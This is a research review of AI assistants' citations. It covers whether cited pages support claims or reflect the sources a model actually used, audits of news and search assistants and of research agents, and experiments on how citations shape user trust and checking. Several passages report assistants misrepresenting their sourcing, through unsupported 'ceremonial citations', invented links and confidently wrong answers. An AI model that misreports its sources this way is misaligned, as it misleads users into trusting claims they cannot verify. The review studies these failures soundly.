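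The experiment measured how often a phrase planted by the researchers drew a citation. The paper's summary overstates this result when it reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be much lower.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control, running the same question without the planted words. For passages that the model had already cited for something else, the control rate was 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, so a high rate with the planted words proves nothing. The result was clearer for passages the model had not already cited, because their control rate was almost zero.

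In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set answered from web text. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, though strictly it is the share of citations that four copied words could move. The answer may still have come from the original passage, but the citation did not reliably show that.

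They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. This training did not make the citations more faithful. Two agents performed much like the original and the third was slightly worse. The experiment could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original answer, that answer must have come from memory, because none of the passages now contained it.

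The share of such answers ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the other cases where the test gave a clear result, the models followed the altered passages, which is consistent with Jeripity Venkata's finding that models defer strongly to documents. The share also depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years, probably because an absurd date is easier to reject.

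The test detects only cases where the model's memory overrides a passage that contradicts it. When the two agree, as they usually do, the researchers can't tell which one the model used, so the true rates of correct but unfaithful citations may be higher than those measured.

The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters each attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these remembered answers, about the same rate as for answers from the passages. The largest Qwen model was more helpful in about a quarter of its records, where it reported the date in the passage, gave the date it remembered, and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

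Natural language inference classifiers did no better than chance at telling answers the model remembered from answers it took from the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with what it remembers. That explanation suits everyday use but not their own test, in which no passage contained the remembered date. It seems more likely that the classifiers overlooked the changed date and so failed to judge whether the passage supported the answer.

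Another approach, one of three measures in *ProvenAI* (2026), is to remove a document and see if the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, though, the model may have used another page with the same fact. Abbas and colleagues found that removal tests only weakly separated remembered answers from the rest. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that the text of an answer can never show whether the model used the document it cites, and instead alters components inside the model to find which ones produce citations. This requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial assistants. The experiments by Wallat, Khan and Abbas and their co-authors also used open models, mostly small ones, so the rates they found may not hold for the assistants that most people use.

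### Audits of search and news assistants

Auditors of commercial products mostly measure whether the cited page supports the claim, which they can check without access to the product's internals. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early audit, found that citations fully supported roughly half of the sentences, according to Abbas and colleagues. The products it tested are now several generations old.

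Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested in March 2025 whether search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. The researchers used ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, a test version of Grok-3, and Gemini. In each of the 1,600 queries, they asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

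An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results, so the task was feasible. The tools still tended to give wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free ones. Some tools linked to copies of an article on other websites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citation. But most users don't ask an assistant to identify an excerpt, so the test doesn't measure how often citations support answers to ordinary questions.

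The largest study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4o), Gemini (on Gemini 2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers from late May and early June 2025 without knowing which assistant had written each one.

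The journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers. This category included claims that the cited page did not support, but also answers with no direct source, so it is broader than citation recall. Gemini accounts for most of it:

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 15% | 18% |
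| Perplexity | 15% | 16% |

Without Gemini, the sourcing figure for the other three assistants falls to 18%. Gemini also had the lowest rate of factual inaccuracy, which shows that an assistant can be fairly accurate while giving readers no good way to check its answers. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify. In one answer, it credited CBC News, a Canadian broadcaster, for an explanation of the Los Angeles fires, but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC.

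The wording of the questions may have contributed to this, since each one began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without finding a suitable page. However, the other assistants had the same request, and no more than 4% of their answers had this problem. The raters worked for the broadcasters, so they knew the material well but had an interest in how the assistants treated it.

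All four assistants made other errors. ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, but many of them were on neither of the pages it cited. Perplexity listed nine sources for an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The other six included an article on a 2012 mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations" because they give the impression of research without supporting the claims.

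Among answers that the BBC rated, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the second round. Gizmodo reported that Copilot's sourcing improved the most and Gemini's did not improve. The second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, so easier questions may explain part of the improvement.

The 2025 figures shouldn't be read as error rates for today's assistants, because these products have changed since. By October 2025, free ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and newer models have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures in July 2026.

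Figures for whole answers are also easy to misread next to figures for individual claims, because an answer with several claims has several chances to include an unsupported one. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims in AI Overviews were unsupported. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 11% chance of lacking support, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.89<sup>10</sup>, or about 69%. That is higher than the 31% of answers in the BBC and EBU study, but the journalists in that study counted only significant problems, so the two studies may not be far apart.

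### Invented and broken links

Early versions of ChatGPT, which had no search, often made up titles, authors and web addresses. The Tow Center also found invented links in tools with live search, although the software should be able to prevent this by restricting citations to pages that the search returned. The broadcasters found invented links in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. Some of these links appeared to lead to the broadcasters' own websites. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, worried that readers who followed such a link on a controversial topic would think it had deleted an article without explanation.

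A link may fail to open even if the model didn't invent it, because the publisher may have moved or deleted the page, put it behind a paywall or blocked automated visitors. Onweller and colleagues count all of these as failures, but at least 94% of the links from each of the 11 leading commercial models they tested still worked.

According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), existing benchmarks for research agents assessed the quality of reports and whether sources supported claims, but not whether the cited URLs existed. A reader who clicks on a dead link can tell something is wrong, but working links to pages on the right subject are much more common, and they give no such warning when the page doesn't support the claim.

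### Research agents

Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to agents that ran on 14 models and could search the web. The researchers supplied the agents' instructions, so the results describe the models in this set-up and not the research products that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic sell. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for six of the models:

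| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 never gave a broken link, but more than half of its citations failed the last check. Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 54.2%, scored well below Opus 4.5. The three open models in the test produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

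Agents cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on an agent's tool uses from 2 to 150. The share of citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though more than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. Alternatively, an agent with more material may make more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

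Citation scores on other tests are quite different. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks, systems and scoring rules all differ, so none of these numbers is a general error rate for research agents. The finding on search depth is better supported, because Onweller and colleagues compared each model with itself under the same judge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since that test, and it isn't clear whether those models' citations stay accurate over long searches.

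## How a visible source changes trust

Many citations don't support the claim beside them, so it matters whether users trust an answer more just because it has citations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two possible effects. Users may open the links and catch errors, which would reduce overreliance. Or they may take the links as a sign of credibility and accept the answer without checking, which would make them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

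Three main experiments have measured how showing an answer's sources affects people's trust. Any gains were small, and the evidence that bad citations raise trust as much as good ones is weaker than the published summaries suggest.

### Valid and random links

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each ask ten questions of their own choice. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations with every answer, depending on their group. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when they hovered over it. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

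Some of the people who saw citations got "valid" links, and others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. After GPT-4 had written an answer, software searched Google for the answer's text and used the top one or five results as the valid links. The researchers don't report checking that these pages supported the answer, so "valid" means little more than "on the right subject".

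| Citations | Average trust | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | 1,064 |
| One | 8.10 | 959 |
| Five | 8.17 | 1,017 |

Both groups with citations gave significantly higher ratings than the group without. The difference between one citation and five was not significant.

These averages combine valid and random links. To separate them, the researchers fitted this equation:

trust = baseline + 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (citation is random) + adjustments for age, education, politics and other traits

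An answer with valid citations scored 0.394 points higher than one without citations, while an answer with random citations scored 0.126 points higher (0.394 − 0.268).

The results don't establish the abstract's claim that citations increased trust even when they were random. Ding and colleagues never directly tested the 0.126-point gain from random citations. Judging by the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings, its margin of error is about 0.2 points either way, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Their one direct comparison covers only random citations that participants had hovered over. Answers with those citations averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers with no citation, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). Overall, random citations earned less trust than valid ones and possibly a little more than no citation.

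The gap between valid and random links is also open to doubt. Participants could tell them apart only by hovering, and they hovered on 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). If hovering explained the whole gap, and was equally common in both groups, ratings would have had to fall by about 2.7 points on the answers people checked. But the checked answers with random links were less than one point below the average for cited answers. People's trust in later answers also did not fall after they looked at a random link.

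Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the gap. The analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten and some people rate everything highly. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the true margins of error would be almost twice as wide. The gain from valid citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between valid and random citations would not.

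### One bad link per answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2024, with 4,927 US adults. Everyone read answers collected from Google's AI Overviews to the same nine questions. Five questions were about disputed policies, such as gun control and immigration, and the others were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them.

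Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, from 1 to 7. The researchers reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings. They also asked participants how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend.

References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. The main analysis again treats ratings from the same person as independent. As a stricter test, the researchers shuffled the group assignments 500 times and counted how often a difference this large arose by chance. The p-values were 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, so both effects are probably real but small. The gain in trust is 1.5% of the scale's range, compared with 4.4% of the range for valid citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

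To test bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers. The new link was broken on five questions and led to an irrelevant page on two. They excluded the other two questions because Google's original answers already had faulty references. A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that one bad link in an answer, usually a broken one, does little to reduce trust. Li and Aral conclude more broadly that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated, but they didn't test answers whose references were all bad. Their estimate for irrelevant links is also too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the entire gain from references.

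Participants don't seem to have noticed the bad links, which did not significantly change how long they spent on a page or how often they clicked. References in general added 5.9 seconds and 0.33 clicks per question. The click count includes clicks on the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source. People spent the longest on their first question, but a bad link there did not significantly lower their trust either.

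References significantly increased both trust in an answer and willingness to share it when the topic was jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, or policies to fight inflation. They produced no significant increase for gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy, universal healthcare, vaccines or climate change.

The inflation answer was the clearest case in the experiment of visible sources making a false answer more convincing. It recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Anyone who read the article's title had good reason to doubt the answer, yet people trusted it more with the references than without them.

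References also had a larger effect on people without a college degree, people who had never worked in technology, and Democrats. The paper's closing discussion also includes people with little experience of generative AI, but its results show no significant difference by how often people used these tools.

### Source icons in a screenshot

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. In the experiment, 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The user in the screenshot asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was correct in some screenshots and incorrect in others. The incorrect labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a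 day, five times the correct dose.

Beneath the answer was one of six displays:

- nothing
- icons for the sources
- a label giving the chatbot's confidence as high or low
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage for confidence
- source icons along with a sentence in the answer suggesting high or low confidence

People rated the chatbot higher with source icons than with some of the confidence displays, but not significantly higher than with no display. They trusted it slightly more (0.157 standard deviations) with icons than with a confidence percentage, and their overall impression of it was better with icons than with a percentage or a bubble. Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any two displays.

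The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. After that, the display made no significant difference to trust, while trust in a correct answer was almost two standard deviations higher than in an incorrect one. This is unsurprising, since an icon adds little once the reader knows the answer is right. The first impression could still do harm outside an experiment, where users often don't learn whether an answer was correct, or may act on it before they find out.

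### Political and subjective questions

A citation may not help much if the reader disagrees with the answer. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) tested this with versions of ChatGPT that the researchers told to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative. The answers covered healthcare, the environment, gun laws, abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and each had three citations or none. Participants rated screenshots of six answers, and the analysis covers the 66 people who described themselves as liberal or conservative.

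Citations had no significant effect on trust in the chatbot's competence or morality, whether or not the answer agreed with the participant's politics. But participants rated answers from their own political side higher than answers from the opposing side, by 0.55 points for competence and 0.97 points for morality on a seven-point scale. Moderate answers scored almost as high as those from the participant's own side.

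The study was too small to detect a gain as modest as the one Li and Aral found. ChatGPT also wrote the cited and uncited answers separately, so the two sets differed in more than their citations. Still, the result fits with Li and Aral's finding of no significant gain for gun control, immigration or healthcare, though less well with the gain they found for police oversight, another divisive subject.

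When participants chose their own questions, Ding and colleagues found that answers to political questions earned 0.31 points more trust than other answers, after adjusting for citations. The researchers suggest that participants phrased these questions in ways that invited answers they already agreed with. Answers to factual questions also earned more trust than others, by 0.37 points.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers and explain which they trusted more. On factual questions, participants often based their choice on the sources, and one wrote that the quoted sources "look authoritative". On subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best, participants tended to dismiss the sources.

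### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Questions | How sources appeared | Gain in trust, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 303 | Ten of the participant's own | Numbers that revealed a web address on hovering | 4.4% for valid links |
| Li and Aral | 4,927 | Nine set questions | Clickable references | 1.5% |
| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 | One set question | Icons in a screenshot | Not significant |
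| *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* | 66 | Six set political questions | Citations in a screenshot | Not significant |

The results may conflict less than they appear to. Although Warren and colleagues had more than 5,000 participants, only about 520 saw source icons alone and about 520 saw no display. Comparing perceived accuracy between these two groups gives a margin of error of roughly 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The gain Li and Aral found would be about 0.06 points on that scale, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. The gain Ding and colleagues found would be about 0.18 points, which is harder to reconcile with the result.

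People also had less reason to pay attention to sources in a screenshot, because they couldn't open them and saw only one answer. Ding and colleagues let people choose their own questions and gave them ten answers. These participants may have cared more about the answers and already known some of them. A citation can look like confirmation to someone who already knows the fact, but a reader has little to confirm when a stranger asks about a plant.

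None of these experiments required participants to act on an answer. A rating of 8 instead of 7.7 may not change what someone does, and people's accounts of their own behaviour are not a reliable substitute for observing it. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users of AI chatbots, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. The most common methods included searching online and reviewing the sources the chatbot provided. The main reasons were to confirm the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to check before passing the information on (52.2%), while 38.9% mentioned high-stakes subjects.

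Participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues checked citations "sometimes" only in a loose sense. Of the 197 who saw citations, 83 (42%) hovered over at least one during the ten questions. Hovering was more common among those shown five citations (59 of 101) than among those shown one (24 of 96). Most answers went unchecked, and hovering revealed only the page's address, not its contents.

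### Two accounts of why a citation persuades

Ding and colleagues draw on two theories of trust. One is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle that people look to others when deciding what to do or believe. On this account, a citation acts as an endorsement because it suggests that someone else supports the answer.

In the other theory, from the philosopher Annette Baier, trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't supervise the repair. A citation gives users a way to monitor the assistant, which may reassure them even if they never use it.

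The researchers treat the theories as compatible, and a citation could well work in both ways. But the theories lead to different expectations, which the experiments can partly test:

| Situation | If a citation is an endorsement | If a citation is an offer of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five citations instead of one | Trust rises, because more sources agree | Trust hardly changes, because one link is enough to check | No significant difference |
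| Sources that users can see but not open | Trust rises | Trust does not rise | No significant rise in two studies |
| A bad link that nobody opens | Trust rises as usual | Trust rises as usual | No significant loss of trust |
| A user who checks | No clear expectation | The user trusts the answer less than others do | Lower trust among those who hovered |

The idea that a visible source affects trust by offering users a chance to check the answer fits these results slightly better, but each result has another possible explanation. Five citations might have had a larger effect if participants could have seen the publishers' names without hovering. The screenshot studies differed from the others in several ways besides the missing links.

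It is also unclear whether people hovered because they already doubted the answer or came to doubt it after seeing the address. Li and Aral's behavioural data are mixed on this point. For each extra point of trust, people spent 1.1 seconds less on the page, as Baier's theory would suggest, but made about 0.1 more clicks.

Endorsements can affect trust, though the direct evidence for this doesn't come from citations. Li and Aral showed another group a made-up figure for the percentage of users who had found AI answers on the topic helpful. Trust was 0.213 points lower when the percentage was low than when it was high, a difference more than twice the effect of adding references.

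Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who described using a source both as an endorsement and as a way to check the answer. One judged sources by their reputation among people who had relied on them before. Another said they would click on a link, but probably not when in a rush. A third instead took a link as a sign that the chatbot had done research, but software can attach a link without doing any, as the random links show.

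Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot, which would not expose an error in those sources.

A better test would keep the answer the same and separately vary the named publisher's reputation and whether the link opens. If reputation mattered more, naming a respected publisher would be enough to make users trust a claim, even one the publisher never made. If the link mattered more, users would be trusting the answer because they could check it, even though most of them don't. In either case, the citation raises trust before anyone has read the source.

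### Why higher trust is not enough

None of the three main experiments showed that citations made trust better calibrated by widening the gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers. Ding and colleagues did not analyse whether GPT-4's answers were right. Li and Aral found higher trust in at least one wrong answer. Warren and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers, but didn't report whether source icons helped people tell them apart. Across all the displays, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of incorrect ones at 3.63, so a good display had plenty of room to help people distinguish them.

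Citations that raise trust equally in correct and incorrect answers can still be worthwhile if the assistant is usually right. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, and citations lead people to accept an extra 4% of correct answers and an extra 4% of incorrect ones. Over 1,000 answers, people accept 36 more correct answers and 4 more incorrect ones. This is a net benefit unless an incorrect answer does more than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. For an assistant with accuracy *p*, the break-even ratio of harm to benefit is *p* / (1 − *p*). The harm is probably below that limit for advice on watering a snake plant, but it might not be for advice on a blood pressure drug, where an incorrect answer could give five times the right dose.

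Showing sources can raise trust in good answers more than in bad ones when the two look different. In the study by Łajewska and Balog, one answer in each pair was deliberately weaker. Participants first chose between the two without any explanation, then saw them again with accurate explanations of their quality. For some pairs, the explanation listed supporting passages for the better answer and noted that the weaker one had no traceable origin. For others, it linked each statement to its source or identified what the weaker answer had missed. Across all pairs, participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons before the explanations and 165 afterwards.

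Six of the 21 crowdworkers supplied 60% of these comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people. The crowdworkers could also read in the notices that the weaker answer had a problem. When an assistant puts similar links on every answer, users get no such warning and have to open the links to find out which are good.

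## Whether users check sources, and whether checking corrects errors

Users can catch a wrong answer by its citation only if they open the cited page, read it and notice that it doesn't match the answer. People seldom open the page, and those who do often still accept the wrong answer.

### How often people open a cited source

In Ouyang and Narechania's study of 12 students using nine assistants, the students hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at rates of about 22% and 12%. They often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even with Qwen, whose references scored lowest for accuracy. Most of the assistants still got an average satisfaction rating above 4 out of 5. The researchers recorded only mouse movements, so they would have missed anyone who read a publisher's name without pointing at it.

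People click on cited sources much less often in ordinary web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing an Overview (26% against 16%).

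Google told The Register that Pew's study had a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to The Deep Dive (2025). The method does have weaknesses, since Pew counted clicks on only the first three cited links and collected the Overviews by repeating the searches in April, by which time some Overviews may have changed. But if users commonly opened sources, these weaknesses would have to be very large to hide it.

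Google shows Overviews mostly for longer searches and questions, and people might click on results less often after such searches even without an Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's later paper on the same data, adjusts for the length and form of the search and for differences between users. Clicks on results were still less common when an Overview appeared.

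Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment with 1,065 US Chrome users, whom they recruited in January 2026 and followed for up to two weeks. For one group, a browser extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. The Overviews cut these clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's later estimate. Links inside the Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks.

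Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Someone may open a cited page to buy a product, or check an Overview against an ordinary search result instead. Many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, also need no checking. Still, the data show that few people who read an Overview open the pages it cites. Agarwal and Sen's participants rated the quality of their searches about the same with or without Overviews, so they don't seem to have felt they were missing anything.

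### What people say and what they do

Nearly all the chatbot users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they verified answers some of the time, but they could include people who check only one answer in a hundred.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, compared what people said with what they did. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, with links. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

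Most participants either always checked answers on ordinary web pages, as opposed to chatbots and AI summaries, or never did. Of the 199, 82 visited such pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, and only 33 said they always checked. Participants exaggerated how selectively they checked more than how much they checked.

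Participants were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Their general trust in chatbots was a much better predictor of whether they did, with those who trusted chatbots more consulting other sources less. They also searched more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but this judgement was unreliable and led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

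Only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited were linked in the chatbot's answers. Participants who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own search, partly because the researchers had put a search button beside every question. Users can therefore check answers often while rarely clicking citations. An independent search can also help by turning up pages that contradict the one the assistant cited.

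Searching didn't clearly help, however. Participants who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, but those who consulted more AI sources were. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking answers with a second AI tool, but the evidence for that advice is thin, because the same person did no better on questions where they used more AI sources than usual. The result may reflect the kind of person who uses several tools.

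These participants probably checked sources more than most people do. Many others dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them.

### An experiment on whether sources prevent errors

The clearest evidence on whether sources improve people's decisions comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Its main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 US participants and a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied three things about Theta's answers, each with two settings:

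- the answer was correct or incorrect
- it came with an explanation or without one
- it came with three clickable sources or none

Each participant saw all eight combinations, with a different question each time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). Participants could open the links but were told not to run their own searches. They gave their own answer to each question and never learned whether it was right.

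| | Neither | Sources only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with an incorrect answer | 78.2% | 68.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | −11.0 | +5.2 | −4.6 | +3.0 |
| Opened a source for a correct answer | – | 28.2% | – | 25.0% |
| Opened a source for an incorrect answer | – | 27.9% | – | 22.1% |

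Without sources, people agreed with incorrect answers more often than with correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more likely. When sources were added, with or without an explanation, people agreed with correct answers more often than with incorrect ones, so their trust was better calibrated.

When answers had no explanation, showing sources reduced agreement with incorrect answers by 10.0 percentage points and increased agreement with correct ones by 6.2 points. The increase alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002). When answers had an explanation, the same effects were smaller, at 5.9 and 1.7 points. This difference could be due to chance, because there was no significant evidence that explanations changed how sources affected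 agreement.

Explanations alone made people agree more with both correct and incorrect answers. Most assistants explain their answers by default, so the last two columns of the table are closer to ordinary use.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had links, and the remaining 74 did so for only some of those answers. As in the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants did not check incorrect answers more often than correct ones.

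Opening a source went with better results, but it was far from a cure:

| | No sources shown | Sources shown, none opened | Source opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| User was right when Theta was right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| User was right when Theta was wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

Theta gave an incorrect answer with sources 616 times. Participants opened a link in 154 of these cases and still got the question wrong in 63% of those 154. They answered correctly after opening a link in about 57 cases, or 9% of the 616.

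Participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful in general, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the page. In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the links, which suggests that reading accounted for some of the improvement.

In a smaller study in the same paper, sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud on a video call. One question involved putting one grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number of grains on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size for the board. A participant first accepted its answer, then looked at the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Across the study, people who checked the sources of a wrong answer ended up with the right one in seven cases and kept the wrong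 one in four.

### An assistant that is right 90% of the time

Theta was right only half the time, much less than a good assistant. The experiment's figures can still give a rough idea of what sources would do for a more accurate one. If *p* is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, then

user accuracy = *p* × (user accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − *p*) × (user accuracy when the assistant is wrong)

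The questions had two possible answers, so a user who disagrees with a wrong answer is right. With explanations but no sources, 82.8% of users agreed with a wrong answer, so 17.2% were right. For an assistant that is right 90% of the time:

Without sources: 0.9 × 78.2% + 0.1 × 17.2% = 72.1%

With sources: 0.9 × 79.9% + 0.1 × 23.1% = 74.2%

Sources therefore add about 2.1 percentage points. Over 1,000 answers, users would reject about 6 more wrong answers and accept about 15 more right ones. Most of the benefit comes from reassuring people about right answers, but only because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

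The best display also depends on how accurate the assistant is:

| Display | User accuracy if the assistant is right 50% of the time | User accuracy if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Sources only | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation only | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Both | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources without an explanation work best when the assistant's accuracy is low, because they make users more willing to reject its answers. Sources with an explanation work better when accuracy is above about 57%.

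These figures are only illustrative. The gain of 2.1 points depends mainly on the small rise in agreement with correct answers, from 78.2% to 79.9%, and its margin of error is roughly six points either way. The questions were also unusually hard, and on easier ones users would catch more errors unaided and reject fewer right answers, leaving less for the sources to improve. People who had used an assistant for months and found it usually right might open its links less often than these participants did.

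The quality of the sources matters most. Theta's links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate, so a user who opened one could usually find evidence against a wrong answer. The audits of search assistants and research agents found that their citations are often worse. The researchers who tested Theta suspect that broken or useless links would not help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. That worry is reasonable, since Li and Aral found that one bad link per answer did not significantly reduce trust.

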